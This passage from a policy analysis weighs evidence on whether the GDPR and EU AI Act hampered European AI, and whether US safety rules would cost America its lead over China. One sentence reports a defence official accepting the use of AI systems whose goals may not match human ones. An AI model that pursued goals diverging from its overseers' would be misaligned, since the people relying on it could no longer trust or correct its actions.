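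Martin and von Grafenstein expected to find modest effects but concluded that, on balance, the GDPR significantly harms innovation in Europe. The evidence for this conclusion is strongest for young firms that rely on personal data and much weaker for the economy as a whole.

### Does the evidence carry over to AI?

Some evidence about the GDPR bears directly on AI, because the law already applies whenever a developer trains a model on personal data. In 2024, 52% of German companies told the industry association Bitkom that the law obstructed their use of AI, up from a third in the two previous years. The research institute ZEW found a lower share among firms in the information economy, at 24%, up from 13% in 2020. These surveys record what managers believe, so they can't be used to estimate how much AI a firm would have used without the law.

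Patent data suggest that the GDPR had a small effect. Martin and von Grafenstein cite a study in which EU companies' patents for AI methods that need a lot of data fell by 1.5%, while those for methods that need less data rose by 1.6%. (Tomić and Dragičević's patent study also covers the GDPR.) There is also some evidence of a benefit. Among 11 large American financial companies, those with more European business later invested more in AI, perhaps because the GDPR had made them organize their data. But the sample is very small, and these firms are among the world's richest.

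The EU is now reconsidering the GDPR. *From Compliance to Innovation* (Padova and Thess, 2026) recommends aligning the law's restrictions with the needs of AI development. According to *Reformimpulse für den EU-Regulierungsrahmen* (Paal, 2026), negotiations on the data part of the EU's simplification package will run into early 2027. Until they finish, European AI firms must comply with both the GDPR and the AI Act, so it is easy to blame one law for the effects of the other.

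The GDPR is most useful as a precedent for how new AI rules may affect start-ups that sell high-risk systems. A young company making recruitment software under the AI Act resembles the firms that lost the most American funding after 2018. It relies on data and has large fixed costs, and investors don't yet know how officials will interpret the law. If it builds on another company's model, it also depends on that company's documentation, much as earlier start-ups waited for Google and Facebook.

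Extra time alone may not get firms ready to comply with new rules. The GDPR gave firms two years to prepare, yet in late 2017 only 37% of German firms in knowledge-intensive services aimed to comply fully by the deadline. The EU's postponement of its high-risk AI rules to December 2027 will help most if detailed guidance arrives well before then.

The GDPR covers nearly every organisation that handles personal data, whereas the AI Act puts its heaviest product rules on high-risk uses, which Renda and colleagues estimate at perhaps a tenth of AI systems. A 21% fall in American-led deals across all kinds of start-up therefore does not predict the AI Act's effect on deals. The GDPR also limits access to data that firms need, while a duty to test and document a system adds work but mostly leaves the developer free to use the same inputs.

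The GDPR evidence is a poor guide to the effects of laws on frontier developers. New York's heaviest duties, for example, begin at $500 million in revenue, so they exempt the new ventures hurt most by the GDPR. Frey and Presidente found no significant fall in profits among firms with large assets. Start-ups could still lose indirectly if a developer delayed a model they wanted to build on, but none of these studies measures that effect.

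The results also apply less well to the United States than to Europe. Much of the drop in European investment came from foreign investors, who had to judge start-ups under an unfamiliar law and became more inclined to invest near home. Under a federal AI law, American funds that back American start-ups would be the local investors and would have the legal knowledge they lacked in Europe.

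## Has the EU AI Act held back European AI?

The AI Act is harder to study than the GDPR because its most expensive duties do not apply yet. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its bans took effect in February 2025 and its duties on general-purpose models in August 2025, according to the start-up platform Vestbee. The duties on high-risk systems have been postponed to December 2027, or to August 2028 if the AI is part of a product such as a medical device, according to Donawa's *MedTech Europe disappointed with EC conclusion on AI Act* (2026). Most research on the Act therefore measures how firms and investors reacted to a proposal.

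### The charge, and the products that came late

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made an influential case against European regulation in a 2024 report on the EU's competitiveness. According to Tomić and Dragičević's *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (2026), Draghi counted the regulatory burden among the main causes of Europe's lag, because accumulating compliance duties lead firms to spend money on documentation instead of research. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, director-general of the trade association DigitalEurope, told DW that small companies faced a "tsunami" of overregulation and that many were leaving the European market. Both complaints are about EU rules as a whole, so neither shows how much the AI Act adds to the burden.

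Some developers have kept products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text, and Apple held back new AI features. In 2026 OpenEvidence, a medical AI service popular in American healthcare, withdrew from the EU and Britain, citing regulatory risk, according to *Politics Is Local, But AI Is Everywhere* (FII Institute, 2026). The article, by two lawyers at DLA Piper, argues that Europe's upfront rules hold back innovation more than the lawsuits and state laws that companies face in America. But companies do not always blame the AI Act. Depending on the product, they also cite data protection law or the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms (Markeviciute, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, 2026).

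*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy centre GovAI, checked these explanations against 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% of the releases came later to the EU than to the United States or never came, compared with 7% for the UK. It tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power. The main legal obstacle was data protection law, especially its limits on training models with personal data. The paper found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model.

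The Act had little time to hold back European AI. Its duties on general-purpose models covered only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone. Still, in the first five months of 2026 the four companies did not delay or withhold any public releases in either market, the opposite of what one would expect if the new duties were keeping models out. It is also uncertain whether regulation caused any delays, because GovAI relied on public sources, and a company whose product is not ready has an obvious reason to blame the regulator.

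These delays also harmed Europe less than their number suggests. The EU had to wait only once for the model that then led a widely used index of AI capabilities. That model was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, whose web version arrived 71 days late, though European developers could build on the model from the first day. Meta had the highest rate of the four companies, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU. GovAI suggests that American security policy may now be a greater barrier than European regulation, since US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models in 2026.

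### Start-ups and share prices

After April 2021, AI start-up formation in the EU fell relative to the United States. High fixed costs and legal uncertainty should produce such a fall, but so should an American boom. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) found that as generative AI spread, industries more exposed to it had 20% more start-up formation than less exposed ones. A growing share of the new firms sold AI products. If this increase was larger or began sooner in the United States, it could explain the relative fall even if Europeans were founding more AI companies than before.

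Two checks would help to separate the explanations. The first is whether the gap had already opened by October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, since ChatGPT could not have caused a gap that already existed. The second is whether, within the EU, start-ups selling recruitment or credit-scoring software declined more than those selling AI for video games. The Act should have discouraged founders in the first group much more, whereas an American boom gives no reason to expect that difference. Until somebody runs such tests, the relative fall in start-ups is a reason for concern about the Act but weak evidence of how much harm it did.

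Investment totals are even harder to interpret. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that AI venture capital in the 27 EU countries had not risen above its 2021 level by 2025. The 2021 baseline makes the Act look worse, because that year was the peak of a worldwide boom in venture capital. Very large deals also make up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide, according to the same paper, so one financing round for a data centre can reverse a country's trend.

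*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, examines how share prices reacted to the Commission's proposal for the Act in April 2021. Firms that combined a deep presence in the EU with fast growth in AI hiring earned higher returns around the announcement. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI and for firms with earlier compliance experience, and firm size, foreign exposure and lobbying did not explain it. The paper interprets this as investors valuing "jurisdictional capital", or experience of working under EU rules. The EU share of these firms' revenue also later grew when their competitors had less presence there.

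This is good support for the idea that rules favour firms that know how to follow them, but it does not show that the Act helped European AI. The study compares firms only with each other, so experienced firms would still have come out ahead if the proposal had cut their value by 1% and that of most other firms by 2%. The experienced firms may not be European either, since an American company with large offices in Dublin and Munich also has a deep EU presence. Start-ups have no share price, so the study leaves out the firms most likely to suffer. Investors may also have expected much of the law already, because the Commission had set out its approach in a White Paper in February 2020.

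### Patents

Tomić and Dragičević offer the broadest defence of European rules. They count applications to the European Patent Office before and after the GDPR, the Green Deal (the EU's climate programme) and the AI Act. In core AI fields such as neural networks, EU applications in 2021 were 97.9% above their yearly average for 2016 to 2020. American applications rose by 78.6% and those from the rest of the world by 102.3%. EU patenting did not fall in absolute terms after any of the three, and in green technology it grew by 20.2%, compared with 3.2% in the United States.

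The AI comparison's only data from after the proposal is for 2021, and nearly four months of that year had passed before the Commission published it. Patent applications also come at the end of research projects, so researchers had begun work on most of the inventions filed in 2021 before they could have read the draft law. The figures show that Europe was keeping pace with the United States in AI patents when the Commission proposed the law, but they cannot show what effect the proposal had.

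Tomić and Dragičević also built a synthetic control out of the United States (50%), Britain (22%), South Korea (19%) and Switzerland (10%). After the proposal, the EU's share of core AI patents was 3.8 percentage points higher than the synthetic control's. To see whether chance could explain this, they repeated the exercise for each of 11 other countries as if it had passed the law. The EU's result ranked seventh of the 12, which gives p = 0.583 and is not significant. With only 12 results to rank, no result could have met the usual 0.05 threshold, because even first place gives 1/12, or 0.083.

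They then recounted only patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three, as a proxy for quality. On this count, AI patents grew by 126.7% in the EU and 104.9% in the United States. The proxy favours Europe, because it treats a project shared between Paris and Munich as international but not one shared between Boston and San Francisco.

The same filter reverses their result for the GDPR. After 2018, patents in privacy technology grew by 22.6% in the EU and 47.4% in the United States, but the filtered patents grew by 70.9% in the EU and 44.2% in the United States. Tomić and Dragičević treat the GDPR as their cleanest test because no large subsidy programme came with it. However, they measure privacy technology by patents in computer security and cryptography, which a privacy law ought to encourage. We can learn very little from this measure about firms that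 need personal data to build their products, which lost most in other studies of the GDPR.

The AI Act came with public money, and Tomić and Dragičević acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the law from those of the funding. They also found that a running count of EU policy documents on AI predicted patents better than the date of the Act's proposal did. They attribute this to firms responding to a growing public commitment to AI. It is at least as likely that the Commission wrote more about AI because the technology was advancing quickly.

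### Medical devices

Industry predicted especially large losses in medical devices. COCIR, a lobby group for device makers, said that the Act would raise compliance costs by 30–40% and that European patients would wait three times as long as Americans for devices that use AI.

*Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) examined approvals of AI devices, patent filings and venture capital over six years and found no sustained, statistically significant change after the Act's announcement. The one exception was in OECD data, where average values differed between EU and non-EU countries. That difference may have existed before the announcement, so it is weak evidence that the Act had an effect.

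The result is evidence against the claim that the announcement alone deterred device makers. But COCIR's forecast concerned costs that have not begun. In March 2026, according to the certification company DQS, AI devices still needed certification only under the EU's existing device rules, with no separate assessment under the AI Act. Those rules are demanding, which may be another reason the announcement made so little difference. Hovestadt, a device expert quoted by RAPS (2025), complained that AI products struggle to reach the market and find investors. He proposed dropping the AI Act for medical devices and relying on the older device law, which already covers some aspects of AI.

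### What developers report

The most alarming numbers come from surveys, many of them paid for by groups that want lighter rules. Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), a joint project of European AI associations, covered 113 start-ups. KI Bundesverband, the German AI Association, reported that 33–50% of the start-ups' systems would count as high-risk, far above the 5–15% that the Commission expected, and that 73% of the venture capital investors surveyed thought the law would make European start-ups less competitive. The respondents were judging a draft of the law, and founders worried about a law are more likely to answer a survey about it.

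The most quoted recent figures come from *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025) by ACT | The App Association, a trade association that has urged American lawmakers not to copy Europe. The polling firm TechnoMetrica surveyed 557 owners and senior managers of small technology firms in the EU and Britain for ACT in August and September 2025. Of those who develop AI, 58% blamed regulation for product delays, and 35% said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with EU rules.

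A parallel survey found that 44% of American developers also blamed regulation for delays, although the United States has no comparable federal law. European rules could therefore explain only the difference of about 14 percentage points. Even that difference doesn't measure the effect of the AI Act, because the questions covered regulation in general and 22% of the firms were British. Many of the firms were also friendlier to regulation than ACT is. ACT's summary left out that 61% of them expected rules to speed up the adoption of AI by creating clarity and trust, while only 16% expected rules to slow it down.

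ACT | The App Association also estimates that delays cost the average firm $109,000 to $375,000 a year. Most of this is money that firms could supposedly have saved if AI models had arrived sooner:

missed savings = $1.75 million × length of delay in years × 0.85 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70

The first number is the median firm's operating expenses. The four factors at the end are the share of firms that save money with AI, the share that face delays, the assumed share of savings that depends on the delayed models, and an allowance for workarounds. The formula leaves out how much AI saves, which the firms put at a median of 8.9% of costs, so it treats AI as though it could eliminate all of a firm's operating expenses. Including that figure cuts the estimated missed savings from $78,000–313,000 to about $7,000–28,000, and the total to about $38,000–90,000. Most of what remains comes from ACT's assumption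 that firms that lost clients lost 5–10% of their revenue.

The surveys are more useful as evidence of confusion. The FII Institute article cites a study in which 40% of European AI start-ups were unsure whether their systems were high-risk. Such doubt can delay investment.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy offers a clearer test, because a regulator there made an AI product unavailable almost overnight. On 31 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority found that ChatGPT broke data protection law and banned it. The ban lasted about a month and was based on the GDPR, since the AI Act was still a proposal.

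*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that during Italy's ban on ChatGPT, the shares of Italian firms more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse than those of less exposed ones. According to a summary of the paper by the asset manager Mirova, younger and smaller firms suffered more.

Lost work alone cannot explain a 9% fall. If a company is worth ten times its annual profit, a month without profit costs it less than 1% of its value. Investors may have feared a much longer ban or further restrictions, or other news may have lowered the same Italian shares that month.

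Studies of programmers found a smaller effect, although the first reported a sharp initial drop. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It reported that Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered, while more people turned to tools for getting round the block. The revised version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), complicates that result because it found that output rose among less experienced coders. *Beyond Code* (2025) puts the loss among Italian open-source developers at 6.4% during the ban, after which their productivity returned to its earlier level. GitHub's own AI assistant stayed available throughout, so these programmers did not lose all access to AI.

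Financial analysts allow a cleaner comparison because Italian and foreign analysts often cover the same company. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found that Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts during the ban.

Taking away a popular AI tool therefore does its users some harm, at least for a while. This helps show what Europe loses when a company withholds a product, but it is much less useful for judging the AI Act's main duties, which require firms to test and document high-risk systems and leave the products on sale.

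### How the results can all be true

The same law could lead to fewer start-ups, higher share returns for experienced firms and steady growth in patents, because these measures cover different firms. Suppose the Commission's proposal convinced a few founders that recruitment software would be too expensive to certify, so they never started their companies. An established company with a legal department would then face fewer new rivals, and investors might value its shares more highly relative to those of less experienced firms. Its engineers would keep filing patents as before.

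The Act may also have had almost no effect so far. An American boom could account for the relative fall in start-ups, and the patents filed in 2021 came too early to reflect the law. Only the share price result would then need another explanation, and the paper tests several. The evidence fits a modest shift in advantage from new firms to experienced ones somewhat better than no effect at all. It gives little support to the claim that the Act has already caused a general decline in European AI.

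None of these results shows how the finished law will affect European AI. In April 2021 investors were reacting to a draft written before ChatGPT, and legislators added the duties on general-purpose models later. Firms that expected a strict law in 2021 may find the final one lighter, especially now that they have more time to prepare, or they may find that the paperwork takes longer than anyone assumed.

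### Where Europe's gap comes from

Europe trailed the United States in technology long before the AI Act. Tomić and Dragičević tried to divide the difference in research and development (R&D) spending, as a share of GDP, among six possible causes. They used data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023.

| Possible cause | Share of the EU–US gap |
|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% |
| Industry composition (less high-tech industry) | 48% |
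| Public spending on R&D | 34% |
| Less venture capital | 12% |
| Market size and integration | 8% |
| Strictness of regulation | 1.7% |

The last row does not measure the effect of AI regulation, though it has become attractive to defenders of EU rules. Tomić and Dragičević used the OECD's index of product market regulation, which covers general barriers to competition, such as restrictions on who may enter a trade. A country could adopt the GDPR and the AI Act without much change in its score. Their data end in 2023, the year before the AI Act became law, and cover R&D across the whole economy, of which AI is a small part.

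The other rows add up to more than 150% because the causes overlap, so they are not shares of a total. Some of the "structural" causes are also partly legal. Capital markets, for example, are fragmented partly because EU countries have different company, tax and insolvency laws. A critic of European regulation could fairly count this as support for Draghi, though those laws have nothing to do with safeguards on AI.

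The timing of the gap is better evidence. On Tomić and Dragičević's figures, R&D spending in the EU was 0.80 percentage points of GDP below the American level in 2015–2017, almost the same as in 2005. The gap grew to 1.08 points in 2018–2020 and 1.33 points in 2021–2023. Nearly all of the widening in these averages therefore came after 2017, although they call it gradual. It was well under way before the Commission proposed the AI Act and did not speed up afterwards. The GDPR fits the timing better, but European spending rose throughout, and the gap widened because American spending rose faster. In digital services, European business spent only 15–18% as much on R&D as American business in every year from 2010 to 2022, with no visible break when the GDPR took effect.

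AI makes Europe's shortage of capital matter more. It attracts nearly half of all venture capital worldwide, according to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025), and few other products need so much money before they earn any. Shallow capital markets can also make regulation more damaging. Many European start-ups lost American investors after the GDPR, according to Jia and colleagues, and start-ups in that position have fewer large funds at home to turn to. A calculation that gives finance and regulation separate shares of the gap leaves out this interaction.

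The evidence on talent is less clear than either side suggests. Draghi's report warned of a brain drain, and Tomić and Dragičević reply that European organisations apply for more AI patents with American inventors than the other way round, by about 98 to 77 in 2022. But patent records give an inventor's current address, so European researchers who have left for jobs in the United States, the very people a brain drain would consist of, are counted as American.

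*EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, argues that delaying the AI Act will reduce the EU's credibility as a rule-setter without giving it the scale, capital or technological autonomy it lacks. That is probably right for Europe as a whole, but a ten-person firm facing a first-year bill of €177,000 or more still has good reason to welcome the extra time.

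## Would safety rules cost the United States its lead over China?

Opponents of AI rules in the United States more often object to the delay the rules would cause, whereas critics of EU rules point to lost firms and investment. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, said the country was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and concluded that every month counts, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. By this reasoning, even a well-designed rule could be a mistake, because China could take the lead while American companies spend time complying with it.

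### The case for speed

The strongest argument for speed is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Suppose two countries are equally good at research but one is six months ahead. The leading country's AI becomes good enough to take over much of the research, and its progress speeds up while the other country still works at a human pace. By the time the second country builds a similar system, the first may be ahead by what would once have taken years of research. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argued in a 2018 report, which Abiri cites, that leadership in AI brings compounding advantages that latecomers cannot overcome.

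A second argument, made in the White House's AI Action Plan, is that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Businesses build their products around particular models and chips, and switching later costs them money, so early choices can last.

The military argument is the bluntest. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered the armed forces to adopt AI on the principle that "speed wins". *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that he accepted that moving too slowly is riskier than using systems whose goals don't fully match human ones. The underlying idea is much older than AI. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski argued that a large imbalance of power keeps the peace, because the stronger side has no need to fight and the weaker side would be foolish to.

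A lead of a few months could matter in hacking. If American companies have a model that finds software flaws and China is six months behind, hospitals and power companies can use the model to repair their systems before China has one. A rule that shortens the lead gives them less time to make repairs.

Some people who want stronger safeguards also want to protect the US lead over China. Anthropic argues that democracies should secure a large lead by 2028 to avoid a close, destabilising race. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* opens with a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

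Abiri calls giving up oversight for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if three assumptions hold. The lead must last, because otherwise the country loses the advantage but keeps the risks of haste. Rules must slow progress enough to matter. And getting there first must add more security than careless development takes away.

### How far ahead is the United States?

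Abiri rejects the assumption that the lead will last, largely because test scores have converged. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in March 2026 and called it "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence reported a 3% gap in October, with DeepSeek's best model scoring 81.1 on the LiveBench test and Anthropic's 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

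Percentages are a poor measure of the US lead because scores bunch together on tests that every good model can pass. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% on one mathematics contest, against 99% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and OpenAI's scored 78%. An analyst could therefore report a gap of 3 points or 34 points, depending on the test they chose.

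CAISI turned such scores into months by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty of task − ability of model))

CAISI estimated each model's ability from 16 sets of tests and 35 models. The American model with about the same ability as DeepSeek's was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, its model looked only two months behind. CAISI's estimate is more reliable because it committed to its tests in advance and kept some of them private, so developers couldn't train for them.

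Other estimates in months are similar. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The gap narrowed for a while. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, mostly come from China. The UK's AI Security Institute found that they were four to seven months behind on hacking skills in 2026, compared with six to 10 months through most of 2025, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*.

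In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models at one kind of coding. Axios responded with an article titled *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, British and American government testers reported that Kimi K3 was behind the best American models in cyber capabilities (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. It never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts to exploit software flaws, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

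By late November the gap seemed to be widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the best Chinese model scored 47 on a broad index of AI ability and the best American one 65. It forecasts a gap of up to nine months, because Washington has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad and American companies have made their models harder to copy. These estimates compare public models, so they may understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them.

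Abiri is right that no single model stays ahead for long. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. But every model that overtook the leader was also American. The United States has stayed about seven months ahead of China for more than three years because its companies kept releasing better models, and the case for speed requires only this national lead. Since the lead depends on American companies keeping up their pace, it matters how rules affect that pace.

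The lead in computing power is larger and harder to close. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American AI companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and that American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's total by the end of 2027.

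### How China keeps up

IFP estimates that having 16 times China's computing power should put the United States about 13 months ahead. The actual lead is only about half that, mostly because of capability diffusion, the spread of AI techniques and abilities from leading developers to others.

AI companies learn some of their rivals' methods from published research and open models. In 2017 Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Rivals can also build on the open models a company releases. DeepSeek made smaller versions of its R1 model from Meta's Llama, and Arbel and Tokson report that Meta then set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built R1.

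A company can help its rivals even when it keeps its methods secret. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it disclosed little about how the model worked, but competitors learned that a model could do much better if it reasoned at length before answering. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI compares the effect of such releases to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed once they knew it was possible. Epoch AI also cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

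Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It has ordinary uses, such as making a cheaper version of a company's own model (CNAS, 2026). But Toner (2026) told the US Senate that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used more than 24,000 accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models, in breach of its terms. Alibaba later collected 151 million exchanges in three months. IFP estimates that distillation makes up about 6.5 months of China's expected 13-month lag. However, it cannot fully replace computing power. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that distillation preserves selected skills in smaller models but cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do.

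Theft could close the gap much faster. AI models are stored in private companies' networked data centres, which makes them easier to steal than nuclear secrets in a classified facility. In 2023, hackers took details of OpenAI's technology from its internal systems.

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technologies do not spread this way. Countries have kept their leads for decades in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process for printing the finest patterns on chips. A rival cannot copy these technologies from a paper because they depend on factories, huge investments and manufacturing skills that engineers learn on the job. Arbel and Tokson treat AI as different because its advances spread through publications, online access to models and researchers who change jobs.

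The exception matters more to AI than they allow, because AI companies need the chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines for producing them, and it cannot sell those machines to China. Arbel and Tokson reply that o1 moved the contest from computing power to algorithms, where Chinese companies can innovate too. But ChinaTalk points out that a company with more chips can also run more experiments, so it should find more new algorithms. Two years after o1, the gap is still about seven months, which favours ChinaTalk's view.

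If Chinese companies learn from American models, they may also slow down when American companies do. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment compares the United States to a speedboat and China to the water skier behind it, according to Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026). The comparison overstates China's dependence, since China also has its own chips, researchers and data, but it shows why a month's delay in America would not necessarily shorten the lead by a month.

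### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act cost

The second assumption is that rules slow progress enough to matter. The blogger Scott Alexander tests it against California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. By his account, both bills required the largest developers to publish the document that sets out what their models may and may not do, in addition to the safety policies, whistleblower protections and incident reports already described. Developers also had to test whether their models could help somebody hack critical infrastructure, make biological weapons or otherwise cause mass casualties, and tell the government if they could.

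None of these duties makes a company wait for permission. The main expense is testing. Alexander estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities, spent about $5 million and $15 million a year, and allowed $25 million for a company to do similar work itself. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25–75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told Alexander that complexity, staff and delay would raise the true cost about tenfold, to 1% of the training budget. Later demands, such as outside audits (which Illinois has already adopted) and tracking chips' locations, might add another 1%.

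Alexander concluded that a country able to train a model 10 times as large as China's best could still train one 9.8 times as large. IFP's estimate makes it possible to express this loss in time. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, and if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth 3.25 months:

months lost = 3.25 × log₂(1 + added cost)

An added cost of 2% would shorten the US lead by 0.09 months, or about three days. These are rough figures from 2025, partly based on informal conversations, and testing would be a larger share of the cost of a cheaper model. But even if Alexander's estimate was five times too low and the rules added 10%, the loss would be about two weeks.

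Selling chips to China would shrink the American lead far more than safety rules would. Alexander cites an IFP projection that permitting exports of advanced chips could cut the American advantage in new computing power to about twofold. If the overall advantage fell from tenfold to twofold, the lead would shrink by more than seven months under the same formula. Sacks opposed AI safety rules because of the race with China, yet he pushed to loosen restrictions on chip sales abroad.

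Alexander also argues that the laws' effect is too small for anyone to be sure whether they lengthen or shorten the lead. SB 53 requires developers to report how they protect unreleased models from theft. If such rules make theft less likely, they may preserve more of the lead than they take away. On the figures above, a rule that shortens the lead by three days makes up for that loss if it reduces the chance of losing a seven-month lead by about 1.3 percentage points. That reduction is small, but a reporting requirement might not achieve it, because a company can describe its security without improving it.

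Alexander's other reasons are more speculative. A small rule might prevent a disaster that would lead Congress to pass much harsher rules, and American caution might strengthen Chinese officials who want safeguards. An opponent could answer that small rules also create the offices and habits that make harsher rules easier to pass. These effects are too uncertain to estimate, but they would have to be far larger than the direct cost of reporting duties for those duties to decide who leads.

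Rules on how people use AI could matter more for other kinds of competitiveness. Colorado's original law would have required institutions that use AI in decisions to assess it for discrimination every year. Alexander was much more worried about this law, because it could have deterred schools and small businesses from using AI at all. China is trying hardest to compete in the use of AI. Chan told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through manufacturing, healthcare and government, rather than to build "artificial general intelligence".

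The popularity of Chinese AI companies abroad weakens the argument that the leader in frontier models sets the world's standards. These companies are popular largely because most of them let anyone download their best models for free. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. Buyers who choose on price may adopt Chinese technology even if the American lead grows.

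### What repeated waits would cost

A compulsory wait is a different kind of rule, because it takes time directly instead of a small share of the budget. How much of the lead it costs depends on how far China slows down too:

lead after a delay = L − d(1 − k)

Here *L* is the lead in months, *d* is the delay in months, and *k* is the share of the delay that also slows a follower who depends on the leader. CAISI's estimate gives *L* = 8. Amodei has proposed a delay of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, and the midpoint gives *d* = 2.5. If *k* = 0.4, each delay shortens the lead by 2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5 months, so one delay leaves a lead of 6.5 months and three leave 3.5 months.

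The value of *k* is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Share of delay passed on (k) | Lead after one delay | Lead after three delays | Delay that ends the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 months | 0.5 months | Fourth |
| 0.4 | 6.5 months | 3.5 months | Sixth |
| 0.8 | 7.5 months | 6.5 months | Sixteenth |

If China didn't depend on American progress at all, the United States could keep its lead through three such delays but not four. ChinaTalk argues that China depends on it a good deal. Chinese companies can distill American models, and they can buy training materials for a fraction of what American companies paid months earlier. ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think.

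The effect of a wait also depends on whether it delays release or research. If a company must hold back a finished model from the public for safety tests, its researchers can still use it to work on the next one. The company loses sales, but its research need not slow down, and Chinese companies have to wait longer for a new model to copy. ChinaTalk expects such release delays to preserve the true American lead and possibly increase it. A ban on using the new model in research, or a limit on computing power, does slow the company down, and the formula applies to rules of that kind.

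Limits on computing power may reduce the American lead less than their size suggests, because each step forward takes a multiple of the computing power used for the one before. Under the conversion based on IFP's estimate, American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose one doubling, or 3.25 months of their lead.

The lead also depends on how well companies prevent copying. Anthropic reports early evidence that new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI reports that its testers now recover a model's hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. These defences may not hold, because customers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes, and resellers offer access through foreign accounts.

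If they do hold, *k* will fall, because China will depend less on American models, and each delay will take more off the lead. But the lead will also be longer to begin with. In the extreme case where L rises to 13 months and *k* falls to zero, three delays leave a lead of 5.5 months, compared with 3.5 months in the original example. A government that intends to impose delays therefore has good reason to help companies stop distillation first. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues similarly that the gap that matters is the one that would exist if America slowed down, and that distillation deserves particular attention because it may have a large effect and companies can do something about it.

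Better administration can shorten safety reviews, but may not shorten them enough for frontier AI. To show that oversight need not be slow, Abiri notes that the FDA cut its median review time for new drugs from 26.6 months to about 9.9 months after Congress let it charge fees and modernised its procedures. But a 9.9-month review of every new frontier model would take longer than the United States' current lead over China.

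Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China the United States needs, and nobody had a clear answer. Without one, officials can call any lead too small to risk, including one of 13 months.

### If AI speeds up AI research

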